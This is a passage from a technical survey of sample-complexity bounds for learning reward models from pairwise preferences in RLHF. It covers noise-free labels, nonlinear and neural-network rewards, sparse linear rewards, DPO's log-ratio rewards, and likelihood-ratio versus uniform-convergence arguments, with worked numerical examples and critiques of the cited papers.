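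In d dimensions, a similar comparison in every coordinate gives a lower bound of order d/n once n exceeds d, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √d. Jourdan and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem, and the 2026 paper finds the same gap for labels on single draws. Jourdan and Flammarion point out that the upper bound is for the worst feasible point, while the lower bound is for the best estimator.

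An older result suggests that the feasible set really is this wide. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, locate a person's ideal point in a d-dimensional space from noise-free answers about which of two known items is closer to it. The geometry is the same, with each answer placing the ideal point on one side of a hyperplane. They assume that the ideal point lies within distance R of the origin and draw the items from a normal distribution centred there, with variance 2R²/d in each coordinate. With high probability, all points that fit the answers are then within ε of each other after about

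(R/ε) d log(R√d/ε)

comparisons, up to a constant. They also show that with fewer than (2/e)(R/ε)d comparisons, however chosen, some pair of points at least ε apart would give identical answers. If the items have variance 1, then R is √(d/2), and both results correspond to a width of order d^(3/2)/n, apart from the logarithm. The second result concerns the widest cell anywhere in the ball, which need not be the one containing the truth, so it isn't a proof for Jourdan and colleagues' setting. But it suggests that a better dimension dependence will have to come from choosing a good point in the feasible set, since a sharper bound on the set itself may not exist.

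### Simulations in up to many dimensions

Jourdan and colleagues simulated normal distributions with identity covariance and drew each coordinate of the mean uniformly between 1 and 2. They varied the sample size n with the dimension d fixed at 20, then varied d with n fixed at 10,000. They compared the sample mean, the MLE for noisy labels, the logistic loss on noise-free labels, an arbitrary feasible point and the constrained MLE.

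The first three estimators followed the 1/√n rate, and the two that enforced the labels as constraints followed 1/n. But as the dimension rose at a fixed sample size, the arbitrary feasible point did poorly, while the constrained MLE remained accurate. The bounds explain why the arbitrary feasible point did poorly. With constants set to one, its upper bound of d^(3/2)/n exceeds the sample mean's error of √(d/(2n)) once d is above √(n/2), about 71 at n = 10,000.

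The constrained MLE cannot fail in this way because, in this model, it is the projection of the sample mean onto the feasible set, which is convex and contains the true parameter. Projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any point of that set. As long as the labels are exact, the constrained MLE is therefore at least as accurate as the sample mean on every dataset, in any dimension.

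Jourdan and Flammarion found the same pattern in similar simulations with labels on single draws. They ran 1,000 repetitions in one dimension and 100 in 20 dimensions, with up to 10,000 draws. The constrained likelihood estimator had the lowest error throughout, although for d ≥ 2 the feasible set was not convex and they had to use a local numerical solution.

### How restrictive is the setting?

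Exact labels are the hardest requirement to meet. If each label is flipped independently with probability 1%, the true parameter agrees with every label in a sample of 1,000 only 0.004% of the time. An estimator that requires perfect agreement will then almost always exclude the true parameter, and usually no parameter will fit every label. The natural fix is to look for the parameter that violates the fewest labels, but Jourdan and Flammarion note that this problem can be NP-hard.

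A 1/n rate may still be possible when some labels are flipped at random. If the flip probability ρ is below one half, the probability that the larger draw wins still jumps by 1 − 2ρ as the midpoint passes the mean. Jourdan and Flammarion argue that an estimator that tolerates some violations could use this jump to keep the 1/n rate. Their heuristic calculation gives an error of order 1/(na²) for a jump of size a, until this reaches the 1/√n error available from the draws. With 10% of labels flipped, a is 0.8 and the error grows by a factor of about 1.6. At n = 10,000, the advantage over 1/√n would disappear when a falls to about 0.1, which corresponds to 45% of labels being flipped. They do not prove that any estimator attains these rates.

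Bradley–Terry noise is worse because the win probability passes smoothly through one half, with no jump, at the pairs that determine the feasible set. In the normal example with n = 1,000, the pairs whose midpoints form the ends of the interval typically differ in reward by about 0.002. Under the logistic link, a label for a pair with that difference is correct 50.05% of the time. Human annotators who are reliable on clear cases and guess on close ones would therefore give almost no usable hard constraints. Getting the 1/n rate would require labels from a consistent rule, such as a fixed automatic scorer whose form is known.

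The draws also have to produce near-ties at the true parameter. In the normal example they do so automatically, because they come from the distribution being estimated. Massimino and Davenport show that pairs from a different source can work if the items have the right spread. If the items are too concentrated, almost all the hyperplanes pass near the origin and give little information about how far the ideal point is from it. If they are too spread out, many hyperplanes miss the region where the ideal point could lie. In RLHF, the responses usually come from a language model whose probabilities are not the annotators' reward. Even with exact labels, the draws would then lack the link to the true parameter, and that link is what keeps the constrained MLE accurate in high dimensions.

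The form of the reward matters just as much. Suppose the reward is the log-probability under the unknown distribution minus the log-probability under a known reference distribution. Direct preference optimisation uses a reward of this kind. If both distributions are normal with variance 1 and the reference mean is θ_ref, the reward difference becomes

(x − y)(θ₀ − θ_ref).

The midpoint cancels, so in one dimension every label reveals only whether θ₀ is above or below θ_ref, and the feasible set never shrinks to a point. In higher dimensions, the labels can determine the direction of θ₀ − θ_ref but not its length. Jourdan and colleagues list this as a case in which their assumptions fail, whereas they still hold when a known constant is added to the reward difference. Noise-free labels for an ordinary linear reward also cannot determine the length of θ₀, so a 1/n rate is possible only for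 its direction, as in Hsu and Mazumdar's regime of very large rewards.

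## How does the parametric form of the reward change the conditions?

The proof of the standard bound requires the log loss to be convex in the parameters. The loss is always convex when the reward is linear in the parameters, but it may not be for other parametric forms, even with the same link, labels and compared pairs. The second derivative of the loss shows why.

### Two parts of the second derivative

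For comparison i, let f_i(θ) be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. Let ∇f_i be its gradient with respect to θ, and ∇²f_i its matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating the log loss twice gives its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

average of σ′(f_i) ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ + average of (σ(f_i) − label_i) ∇²f_i.

The first term is nonnegative in every direction. The second term is the reward's second derivative times the prediction error, so it can have either sign.

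For a linear reward, including one with a separate value for each item, ∇f_i is the feature difference z and ∇²f_i is zero. Only the first term remains, and it is at least γΣ, so the curvature of the loss depends only on the link, the reward range and the coverage.

For a nonlinear reward the second term remains, but it has mean zero at the true parameter θ₀, because the predicted probabilities are correct there and the prediction errors have mean zero. The expected Hessian at θ₀ is therefore the first term alone, which is also the Fisher information. A label has a standard deviation of at most ½, so with 10,000 comparisons the average prediction error at θ₀ is typically no more than 0.005. Away from θ₀ the predictions are systematically wrong, and more data does not make the second term vanish.

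### A product of two parameters

Suppose each response has one feature x and the reward is r = abx, with parameters a and b. The reward depends only on the product ab, so the parameter pairs (1, 2), (2, 1), (0.5, 4) and (−1, −2) all give the reward 2x, and we cannot distinguish them from any set of comparisons.

For a pair with feature difference z, the reward difference is abz and its gradient in (a, b) is z(b, a), so the choice of pair only rescales the gradient. At (a, b) = (1, 2) with z = 1, the expected Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0.52 along (2, 1) and an eigenvalue of zero along (1, −2), the direction in which ab stays constant to first order. The zero eigenvalue comes from the parameterisation, so comparing other pairs doesn't remove it, although this often works with linear features.

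The second term also makes the loss non-convex. If the true product is 2 and z = 1, the first response wins 88% of the time. At a = b = 0 the model predicts 50%, the gradient of the loss is zero, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.38 and −0.38. The loss rises along a = −b and falls along a = b, so the origin is a saddle point.

The labels still determine the reward. Writing c = ab gives a logistic regression with one parameter, and the estimate of c has the usual error of order 1/√n. Fixing a = 1 has the same effect. Requiring a = b ≥ 0 also makes the parameters unique, but the reward is then a²x, whose derivative in a is zero at a = 0. If the true reward is zero, an error of order 1/√n in a² becomes an error of order n^(−1/4) in a. The standard parametric rate therefore requires both unique parameters and a reward that changes to first order with any small change in them.

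### A bound with a term that does not shrink

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards. For every allowed θ and every response, they assume that

- the reward is at most V in size,
- its gradient in θ has length at most G,
- its matrix of second derivatives has norm at most K.

A linear reward has V = LB, G = L and K = 0. The comparison covariance Σ is now the average of ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ at θ₀, which equals the earlier definition when the reward is linear. With probability at least 1 − δ, they show that

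√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + K/γ + GKB)B²).

Here γ is the logistic curvature at 2V, the largest possible reward difference. The first term under the root shrinks as n grows, and an analyst can choose a λ that also shrinks. The terms containing K stay constant.

The K/γ term comes from the second part of the Hessian. Each prediction error is at most 1 in size and each ∇²f_i has norm at most 2K, so the proof replaces the whole average by its worst possible value, −2K in every direction, even though positive and negative prediction errors largely cancel near θ₀. The GKB term arises because the gradients at θ̂ differ from those at θ₀. The proof bounds this difference using the size of the whole parameter ball, even if θ̂ is close to θ₀.

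The constant terms can be large. For a mildly nonlinear reward with V = G = B = 1 and K = 0.1, the constants in the proof give an error bound that approaches 3.0 as n grows. The assumptions alone imply that the error is at most 4.

Zhu and colleagues left open how to obtain a bound that vanishes. The product reward shows that a sharper proof under the same assumptions cannot give one. The parameters (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give the reward −x, and both satisfy the paper's constraint that the entries of θ sum to zero. If one is the true parameter, the MLE may be the other. For pairs with feature difference 1, √(ΔᵀΣΔ) between the two is 4, although both give the same reward differences. For a nonlinear reward, this quantity is only a first-order approximation to the reward-difference error, and the approximation can fail badly when θ̂ is far from θ₀. A vanishing bound needs an assumption that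 rules out distant parameters that give the same reward.

### How a local condition removes the term

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) supply one in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. (They are not the group that developed SE-POPO.) They keep the three bounds above and assume θ₀ lies in the parameter ball. They also bound each entry of the reward's second-derivative matrix by c₁ and the gradient of each entry by c₂, so the second derivatives cannot change quickly.

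The proof splits each entry of the second Hessian term into two pieces. The first is the entry's value at θ₀, which is an average of independent terms with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, these values are all at most of order c₁√(log(d/δ)/n). The second is the entry's change between θ₀ and a point on the way to θ̂, which is at most (Gc₁ + 2c₂)|Δ|. The first piece shrinks as n grows and the second shrinks with the error |Δ|, so neither leaves a constant term.

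In one of the paper's toy examples, with two parameters and four possible trajectories, the norm of the second Hessian term fell roughly as 1/√n as the number of comparisons, n, grew from about 100 to 2,000. Zhu and colleagues' proof would use the same constant bound for this term at every sample size.

Combining these bounds with the rest of the standard proof gives an inequality for the error e = √(ΔᵀΣΔ), here with λ = 0:

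a₁e − a₂e² ≤ a₀.

The constant a₀ is of order √(d/n), a₁ approaches γ as n grows, and a₂ measures how nonlinear the reward is. When a₂ is zero, the argument is the same as in the linear case. When a₂ is positive, the inequality holds if e is at most about √(d/n)/γ or larger than about γ/a₂. The inequality alone cannot exclude the second range, where a distant copy of θ₀ could lie.

Two conditions complete the argument. The smallest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance Σ, written λ_min, must be positive, since a₂ contains a factor of λ_min^(−3/2). The parameter ball must also be too small for the larger solutions to fit inside it. For large n, this requires

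B < γ λ_min^(3/2) / (4G(8γGK + d(Gc₁ + 2c₂))).

Under these conditions, and above a minimum sample size, the error is of order √(d/n)/γ. The result agrees with classical large-sample theory, in which a consistent MLE has error of order 1/√n when the Fisher information is invertible. The paper also claims to improve on Zhu and colleagues in the linear case, but only for a fixed positive λ. If λ shrinks with n, both bounds have the same rate.

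### Could a neural network meet the conditions?

The radius condition is very strict. A gradient difference has length at most 2G, so the eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 4G² and λ_min is at most 4G²/d. For a reward with 84 parameters, G = 1, V = 1 and K = c₁ = c₂ = 0.1, B must be below 0.000011 even with the largest possible λ_min. No reward difference can vary by more than 0.00005 within a ball that small, so the reward is almost constant in θ there. The minimum sample size is above 60 trillion comparisons. Part of this strictness comes from a crude step that bounds the norm of a d × d matrix by d times its largest entry, and a better matrix inequality would reduce it.

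An ordinary network with two interchangeable hidden units cannot satisfy all the conditions, even with better constants. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the reward nor the length of θ. A ball centred at zero that contains θ₀ therefore also contains the swapped copy. If the two units have different weights, the MLE has a distant copy with exactly the same loss, and no theorem can show that both are close to θ₀. If they have the same weights, moving the two units in opposite directions leaves the reward unchanged to first order, so λ_min is zero.

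ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, also have continuous families of equivalent parameters. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as in abx, and it makes λ_min zero for any data. A ReLU also has a kink, so the assumptions about second derivatives fail there. Low-rank adaptation, a common way of fine-tuning language models, writes each weight change as a product of two smaller matrices and has the same ambiguity.

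The rank of Σ is at most the number of comparisons n, so λ_min is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters, no matter which comparisons are collected. For example, if a large reward model has 8 billion trainable parameters and 100,000 comparisons, Σ is zero in at least 7.9999 billion independent directions.

Centring the ball on the pretrained weights instead of zero would exclude the swapped copies and fit the paper's stated inspiration, fine-tuning. But the true reward's weights would then have to be very close to the pretrained ones, and the other two problems would remain.

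Chen and colleagues also use λ_min to choose which pairs to label. A second version of their theorem evaluates the matrix Σ at the fitted parameters instead of the unknown θ₀, so an analyst can calculate the matrix and look for pairs that raise its smallest eigenvalue. They tested this with an 84-parameter reward network on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A model trained on 100 comparisons ordered 73.4% of 10,000 test preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen comparisons raised this to 77.4%, and adding 50 chosen by the eigenvalue rule raised it to 96.4%.

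The gain is large, but for this experiment the paper reports only one number per method, with no measure of spread. It plots error against the number of comparisons only for toy examples with two parameters. The theorem cannot explain the gain either. The network takes two states of 17 numbers each and an action of six numbers, and has no output bias, so its 84 parameters are consistent with a single layer of two hidden units. Swapping those units changes the parameters but not the reward. A simpler explanation is that the rule finds pairs for which small weight changes affect the predicted preference, much as optimal design does for linear rewards.

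Many methods avoid these difficulties by treating the network's last-layer outputs as known features, as *Reviving The Classics* (2025) does. If developers train the other layers too, this is only a local approximation. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep reward models.

Another option is to bound the error of the reward function instead of its parameters, so that equivalent parameters count as one function. Wu and colleagues bound the error in reward differences this way for a finite class, without any condition on gradients.

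### Sparse linear rewards

A restriction on a linear reward can reduce the number of comparisons needed without adding any second derivatives. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only k of the d weights in θ₀ are nonzero, without knowing which. They prove that the best possible worst-case squared reward-difference error on the compared pairs is of order

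k log(d/k)/n,

compared with d/n for an unrestricted linear reward. The result covers the logistic and normal links, and holds the reward range and curvature constant fixed.

The upper bound uses the MLE over parameters with at most k nonzero weights. As before, (γ/2)e² ≤ −g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at θ₀. Both θ̂ and θ₀ have at most k nonzero weights, so Δ has at most 2k nonzero entries. For a fixed set of 2k coordinates, the part of g on those coordinates has squared size of order k/n. The set depends on the data, so the bound must cover the worst set, which adds a factor of about log(d/k). The link still provides the curvature, but sparsity restricts the possible directions of error.

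Finding this estimator requires searching over all sets of k features, which is infeasible for large d. A practical alternative is to add an ℓ1 penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss stays convex, and the analyst doesn't need to know k. Yao and colleagues prove two rates for the squared error of the resulting estimator.

| Estimator | Condition on feature differences | Squared reward-difference error |
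|---|---|---|
| MLE with at most k nonzero weights | Every set of k to 2k features has an invertible covariance | k log(d/k)/n |
| ℓ1 penalty | Bounded length | √(k log d/n) |
| ℓ1 penalty | Restricted eigenvalue condition | k log d/n |

The restricted eigenvalue condition requires vᵀΣv ≥ |v|²/2 for every vector v whose weight is concentrated on at most k coordinates. This is weaker than requiring all eigenvalues of Σ to be at least ½, and it can hold when n is below d.

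But it conflicts with the assumption that the curvature constant γ is fixed. A vector with a single nonzero entry is concentrated, so every diagonal entry of Σ must be at least ½. The average squared length of the feature differences is the sum of these entries, so it is at least d/2. With 2,048 features, some feature differences must therefore have length at least 32. If θ can have length 1, the proof has to cover reward differences of 32, where γ is about 10⁻¹⁴. Keeping γ fixed would mean shrinking the maximum length of θ in proportion to 1/√d.

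The conflict comes from bounding θ·z by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is loose when the weights are sparse. If each entry of z is at most 1 in absolute value and θ₀ has length 1 with k nonzero weights, its reward differences are at most √k. A proof using this bound would give a much tighter result, but it would also have to bound the reward differences under the estimate.

Yao and colleagues trained reward heads on frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, with d = 2,048. An ℓ1 penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3% over the same model without a penalty. On rm-static, a dataset of human preferences between responses, about 4.5% of the fitted weights (92) were nonzero with 800 comparisons and about 7.5% (154) with 3,200. If k is the number of nonzero weights and all constants equal one, k log(d/k) is 5 to 7 times smaller than d, while k log d is only 1.7 to 3 times smaller.

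These fitted shares are weak evidence about the true reward, because the penalty itself sets weights to zero and the paper reduces the penalty as n grows. The baseline is also poor for small samples. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 features, a linear reward can usually fit every label, so no finite MLE exists and almost any penalty might help. When the researchers trained the whole network and penalised only the last layer, accuracy rose by 0.9% at the best penalty on a curve fitted to the results.

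Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the features leaves the set of linear rewards and the eigenvalues of Σ unchanged, but usually turns a sparse θ₀ into a dense one. A few named attributes, such as price and camera quality, could plausibly determine which phone someone prefers, but it is less clear why a few coordinates of a language model's hidden layer should determine which response they prefer.

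### Rewards written as log-ratios

For a policy π, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the reward

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)),

up to a constant for each prompt. Here π_ref is the reference policy and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Most papers call this scale β, which already stands for the length of θ₀ here.

For a compared pair, let h be the log-ratio of the first response minus that of the second. The reward difference is τh, so the Hessian is

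average of τ²σ′(τh) ∇h ∇hᵀ + average of τ(σ(τh) − label) ∇²h.

The scale τ is squared in the first term but not in the second, so reducing τ from 1 to 0.1 while holding the reward differences fixed makes the second term ten times larger relative to the first.

In the simplest case the policy is log-linear, meaning that π(y given x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for known features ψ. The normalising constant is the same for both responses and cancels, so h = θ·z − J, where z is the feature difference and J is the known difference in reference log-probabilities. The second term disappears, and fitting the policy is logistic regression with covariate τz and a known offset. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) used this reduction in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, an early statistical comparison of the two approaches.

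Bounded rewards now restrict the policy. If reward differences are at most R, then h is at most R/τ, so the policy can change the reference odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(R/τ). The table applies this to a pair of responses whose true rewards differ by 2 and gives the large-sample standard errors from 10,000 labels on that pair.

| Scale τ | Log-ratio difference h | Change in odds | Standard error of h | Standard error of reward |
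|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 490 million times | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ times | 3.1 | 0.031 |

τ only determines how far the policy must move to represent a given reward, and doesn't affect the labels or their information about the reward. In a long response, even a large log-ratio can come from small changes per token. A log-ratio of 20 spread over 200 tokens changes each token's probability by about 10% on average. But if a policy class limits h to 10, it cannot represent reward differences above 1 when τ = 0.1, so the model is misspecified if the true differences are larger.

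The bound also excludes policies that assign zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce, because the implied reward would be minus infinity. If one response wins every comparison with another, the fit moves towards such a policy for any τ, unless the analyst constrains the policy or stops training early.

The choice of parameters matters even for a fixed set of policies. A table of response probabilities can represent every policy over a finite set of responses. If the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the second derivative of log π is −1/π², which is unbounded as π approaches zero. If the parameters are the logarithms of unnormalised probabilities, h is linear and its second derivative is zero. Nika and colleagues also note that the DPO loss is not smooth for tabular policies, which is why their analysis uses log-linear ones.

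### Does DPO need more comparisons than reward fitting?

Nika and colleagues derived a gap to the best policy of order √(d_R/n) for reward fitting and d_P/(τn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy parameters. Neither rate includes the separate part of the gap that the penalty causes. The DPO rate follows from the Hessian. With the reward range fixed, the squared error of the log-ratio h is of order d_P/(τ²n), and the penalised objective multiplies this error by τ.

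They concluded that DPO could do better in large samples, but the different powers of n don't show that it learns rewards faster. The powers differ because one bound is linear in the estimation error and the other is quadratic. Wu and colleagues later showed that a fitted reward can also give a gap of order 1/n under the penalised objective.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with the same number of parameters. It finds that, for a linear reward and a log-linear policy over whole responses, both need the same number of comparisons because they estimate the same θ.

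The equivalence fails when the policy generates one token at a time. Each token's probability has its own normalising constant, which depends on the earlier tokens. These constants differ between the two responses, so they no longer cancel, and h is nonlinear in the parameters. Learning the policy also requires more than learning the reward, because the probability of the first token must reflect the rewards that later tokens could bring.

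Suppose, as an invented example, that τ = 1 and the reward depends only on the second token. After first token A, the reference policy earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. After first token B, it always earns 0. A reward model needs no weight on the first token, but the optimal policy must raise the log-odds of A over B by log((e + 1)/2), or 0.62. With many possible first tokens, the optimal policy can need nearly all of its weights to be nonzero even when the reward has few nonzero weights.

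Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can have a larger error than a sparse reward fit on a two-token task of this kind, with the second token's parameter fixed. The first-token reward has k nonzero weights out of d. With n comparisons, the best sparse reward fit has a squared reward-difference error of order k log d/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n once n is above roughly d². With d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons, these rates are about 0.00007 and 0.001 if all constants are one.

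The practical consequences are less clear, because the sparse fit again requires a search over sets of features. For the ℓ1 penalty, the paper proves only √(k log d/n), which is 0.008 in the same example, worse than DPO's rate. Since the lower bound for DPO applies only to n above about d², the theorem never shows an advantage for the ℓ1 estimator, though a restricted eigenvalue condition could give it one. An analyst who knew that the reward was sparse could also fit the reward first and convert it into a policy, so the gap comes from searching over policy parameters without using that knowledge.

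Shi and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once with a reward head in place of the output layer. They repeated this for overall-quality and safety labels, with three random seeds. In both tasks, the reward head predicted preferences better than DPO when data were scarce. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not vary or measure sparsity, and replacing the output layer changes more than the number of weights the model has to learn.

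## What rates hold for neural networks and other rich classes, and when the model is wrong?

Bounds on the error of the reward function, rather than of its parameters, can cover ordinary neural networks, because parameter vectors that give the same function count as one. As before, let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on the compared pairs. Proofs that bound e don't require the gradient covariance to have a positive smallest eigenvalue, or the parameters to lie in a tiny ball. The rate depends on how many different reward functions the class contains.

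### Counting the candidate rewards

Wu and colleagues consider a class of M reward functions, including the true one, with values between 0 and 1. Their proof compares each candidate's likelihood with the true reward's. Let p be the probability under a candidate that the first response wins a comparison, let p* be the true probability, and let Λ be the candidate's log-likelihood minus the true reward's. The following version of the proof corrects a constant.

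1. For one label, the expected value of exp(Λ/2) is √(p p*) + √((1 − p)(1 − p*)). This is at most exp(−(p − p*)²/2).
2. The labels are independent, so for n comparisons the expected value of exp(Λ/2) is at most exp(−S/2), where S is the sum of (p − p*)² over the comparisons.
3. By Markov's inequality, Λ exceeds 2 log(M/δ) − S with probability at most δ/M. The chance that this happens for even one of the M candidates is at most δ.
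4. The MLE has Λ ≥ 0, because the true reward is one of the candidates. Therefore S ≤ 2 log(M/δ).

The mean squared error of the fitted preference probabilities is then at most 2 log(M/δ)/n, which is a fast rate.

The slope of the link function converts this into a bound on reward differences. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their differences lie between −1 and 1, where the logistic function has a slope of at least 0.197. Wu and colleagues round this down to 1/(2e), about 0.184, and multiply the squared probability error by its reciprocal, about 5.4. The factor should be 5.4², or about 30, because the errors are squared. Their bound on S also omits the factor of 2 from step 4. The constant in their bound on squared reward differences should therefore be about 59 instead of 5.4, but this doesn't change the rate.

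For wider reward ranges, converting at the end is wasteful, because it puts 1/γ² into the bound. With the logistic link, the expression in step 1 is also at most exp(−γ(reward-difference error)²/8). The same four steps then give

e² ≤ (8/γ) log(M/δ)/n.

If reward differences can be as large as 5, the constant 8/γ is about 1,200, while converting at the end gives a constant of 2/γ², or about 45,000.

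With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons, rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on e² is 0.068, so e is at most 0.26. With a trillion candidates, the bound on e² rises only to 0.12. To extend the bound to new pairs from the same distribution, Wu and colleagues use a multiplicative Chernoff bound, which roughly doubles the constant.

Computers store weights with finite precision, so every neural network belongs to a finite class. The 84-parameter network from the HalfCheetah experiment, stored at 16 bits per weight, can represent at most 2¹³⁴⁴ rewards, so log M is at most 932. Suppose its outputs lie between 0 and 1 and some setting of the weights gives exactly the true reward. A million comparisons then guarantee a squared error below 0.04, even though its hidden units are interchangeable. The parameter-based theorem needed over 60 trillion comparisons for a reward with 84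 parameters. But with 8 billion weights, log M can be as large as 89 billion, and the bound on e² stays above 1 until 3.6 trillion comparisons. Counting weights doesn't explain how large reward models learn from 100,000 comparisons.

The argument extends to an infinite class by approximating it with a finite set of rewards, chosen so that every member of the class is close to one in the set. For linear rewards with d features, coming within ε of every member takes a set of roughly (1/ε)ᵈ rewards, so log M is about d log(1/ε). Taking ε = 1/n gives a squared error of order d log n/n, which is larger than the standard rate by a factor of log n.

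### Why uniform convergence gives a slower rate

Pukdee and colleagues also bound the error of the reward function, but their squared error falls only as 1/√n, even for simple classes. For a bounded class that contains the true reward, their bound on the mean squared error over target pairs is of order

(1/(λ_conn γ)) × (Rademacher complexity + √(log(2/δ)/n)),

with a further factor on the second term that depends on the reward range. Here λ_conn is the connectivity degree. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the rewards in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the compared pairs. It is of order √(log M/n) for M bounded rewards and √(d/n) for linear ones. The second term is of order 1/√n for every class, so no class can have a faster rate under this bound.

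The slow rate comes from uniform convergence, the cruder argument mentioned earlier for linear rewards. It bounds the MLE's excess log loss by twice the largest gap between average and expected loss over the class, as if the random errors in different rewards' losses could have opposite signs.

In fact these errors mostly move together. If y is 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, the log loss at reward difference u is

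(1 − y)u + log(1 + exp(−u)).

For a given pair, only the first term is random. Suppose the true difference in reward is 1, a candidate reward gives 0.9, and annotators label the pair 10,000 times. The candidate's expected loss is 0.0010 higher than the true reward's. Because both average losses are computed from the same labels, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.00044, so the true reward usually has the lower average loss, even though that loss on its own has a standard deviation of 0.0044.

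The table compares guarantees for a million candidates with rewards between 0 and 1. Both columns bound the mean squared reward-difference error on new pairs from the same distribution, with 95% confidence. The uniform bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than Rademacher complexity for a finite class.

| Comparisons | Uniform convergence | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
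| 1,000,000 | 0.060 | 0.0016 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0060 | 0.000016 |

### Localisation

Localisation is the general way to recover the faster rate. It uses the fact that only rewards close to the truth can compete with it in a large sample. The loss is convex in the reward difference even when it isn't convex in the parameters. The inequality from the linear proof therefore carries over to any bounded class that contains the true reward:

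(γ/2)e² ≤ average of (label − true probability) × (reward-difference error).

Let w(e) be the typical largest value of the right side over rewards with root-mean-square error at most e. Uniform convergence in effect replaces w(e) by its value at the largest possible error, and for simple classes that value is of order 1/√n. Localisation keeps the dependence on e and solves (γ/2)e² = w(e). The table gives the results, omitting constants and the reward range. In the last row, s measures the reward's smoothness, roughly as the number of bounded derivatives, and d is the number of inputs.

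| Class | w(e) | Squared error e² |
|---|---|---|
| M rewards | e√(log M/n) | log M/n |
| Linear rewards with d features | e√(d/n) | d/n |
| Smooth rewards, s above d/2 | e^(1 − d/(2s))/√n | n^(−2s/(d + 2s)) |

In the first two rows, w(e) is proportional to e, so dividing by e gives the fast rate. Smooth rewards form a much larger class, and even close to the truth, many small bumps in the reward can fit the label noise. So w(e) shrinks more slowly than e, and the rate is slower than 1/n.

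### Deep networks

Luo and colleagues prove an error bound for deep ReLU networks without assuming that a network can represent the true reward exactly. They assume that

- there is a fixed, finite set of responses, the same for every prompt,
- prompts are points in a d-dimensional cube and have a probability density,
- the true reward of each response is bounded and has smoothness s,
- the comparison graph on the responses has a Laplacian eigenvalue λ₂ bounded away from zero.

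The paper writes the smoothness as β. With n comparisons, the squared reward error, summed over responses and averaged over prompts, is at most of order

n^(−s/(d + 2s)),

up to logarithms and a term for the confidence level. The usual rate for estimating a smooth function from noisy observations is n^(−2s/(d + 2s)), with twice the exponent. Lower-bound arguments for smooth regression carry over to preference labels, because the divergence between two labels is at most an eighth of the squared gap between their reward differences. The usual exponent is therefore the best possible here as well.

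The exponent is half the usual one because of two steps in the proof. For networks of depth D and fixed width, ignoring logarithms, the first step uses uniform convergence to bound the random part of the excess log loss by D/√n. The second shows that approximating the true reward adds at most a multiple of the approximation error to the loss, and this error is of order D^(−2s/d). Setting the two bounds equal gives a depth of order n^(d/(2d + 4s)) and the rate above.

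Both steps can be improved. Localisation would reduce the random part to D²/n. Because the true reward minimises the expected log loss, a small approximation error raises the loss only in proportion to the error's square, which is D^(−4s/d). Both terms are the squares of the earlier ones, so the best depth is the same and the rate becomes n^(−2s/(d + 2s)). By this calculation, the networks that Luo and colleagues analyse already learn at the usual rate, up to logarithmic factors, and the proof gives a looser bound than necessary.

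The table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to cut the squared error by a factor of ten.

| Smoothness s | Inputs d | Luo and colleagues' rate | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 316 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 million | 3,200 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 10²⁰⁵⁰ | 10¹⁰²⁵ |

A linear reward needs only ten times as many. The last row uses the hidden dimension of LLaMA 7B, where neither rate is useful. If reward models on such features learn from realistic amounts of data, the reward must have structure beyond smoothness, such as dependence on only a few directions in the feature space.

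Luo and colleagues tested networks of many sizes on a simulated reward with ten inputs and two responses, using 16,384 training comparisons and 50 repetitions. Widths ranged from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Decision quality rose with network size at first and then fell, and a broad range of sizes performed close to the best. This fits the trade-off between approximation and random error. But the experiment held the number of comparisons fixed, so it doesn't test the rate. For s = 2, the theorem's formulas give a network with 48,384 layers and a width of about a million at this sample size, so they aren't useful for choosing an architecture.

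The coverage condition also appears too weak, because it counts comparisons over all prompts together, while the paper allows the choice of pair to depend on the prompt. Suppose annotators compare A with B on one half of the cube and B with C on the other. The overall graph is connected, but no label on the first half gives information about C. The condition is sufficient if annotators choose pairs the same way for every prompt. The condition is harder to apply to language models, which usually produce different responses to every prompt.

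### When do preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model?

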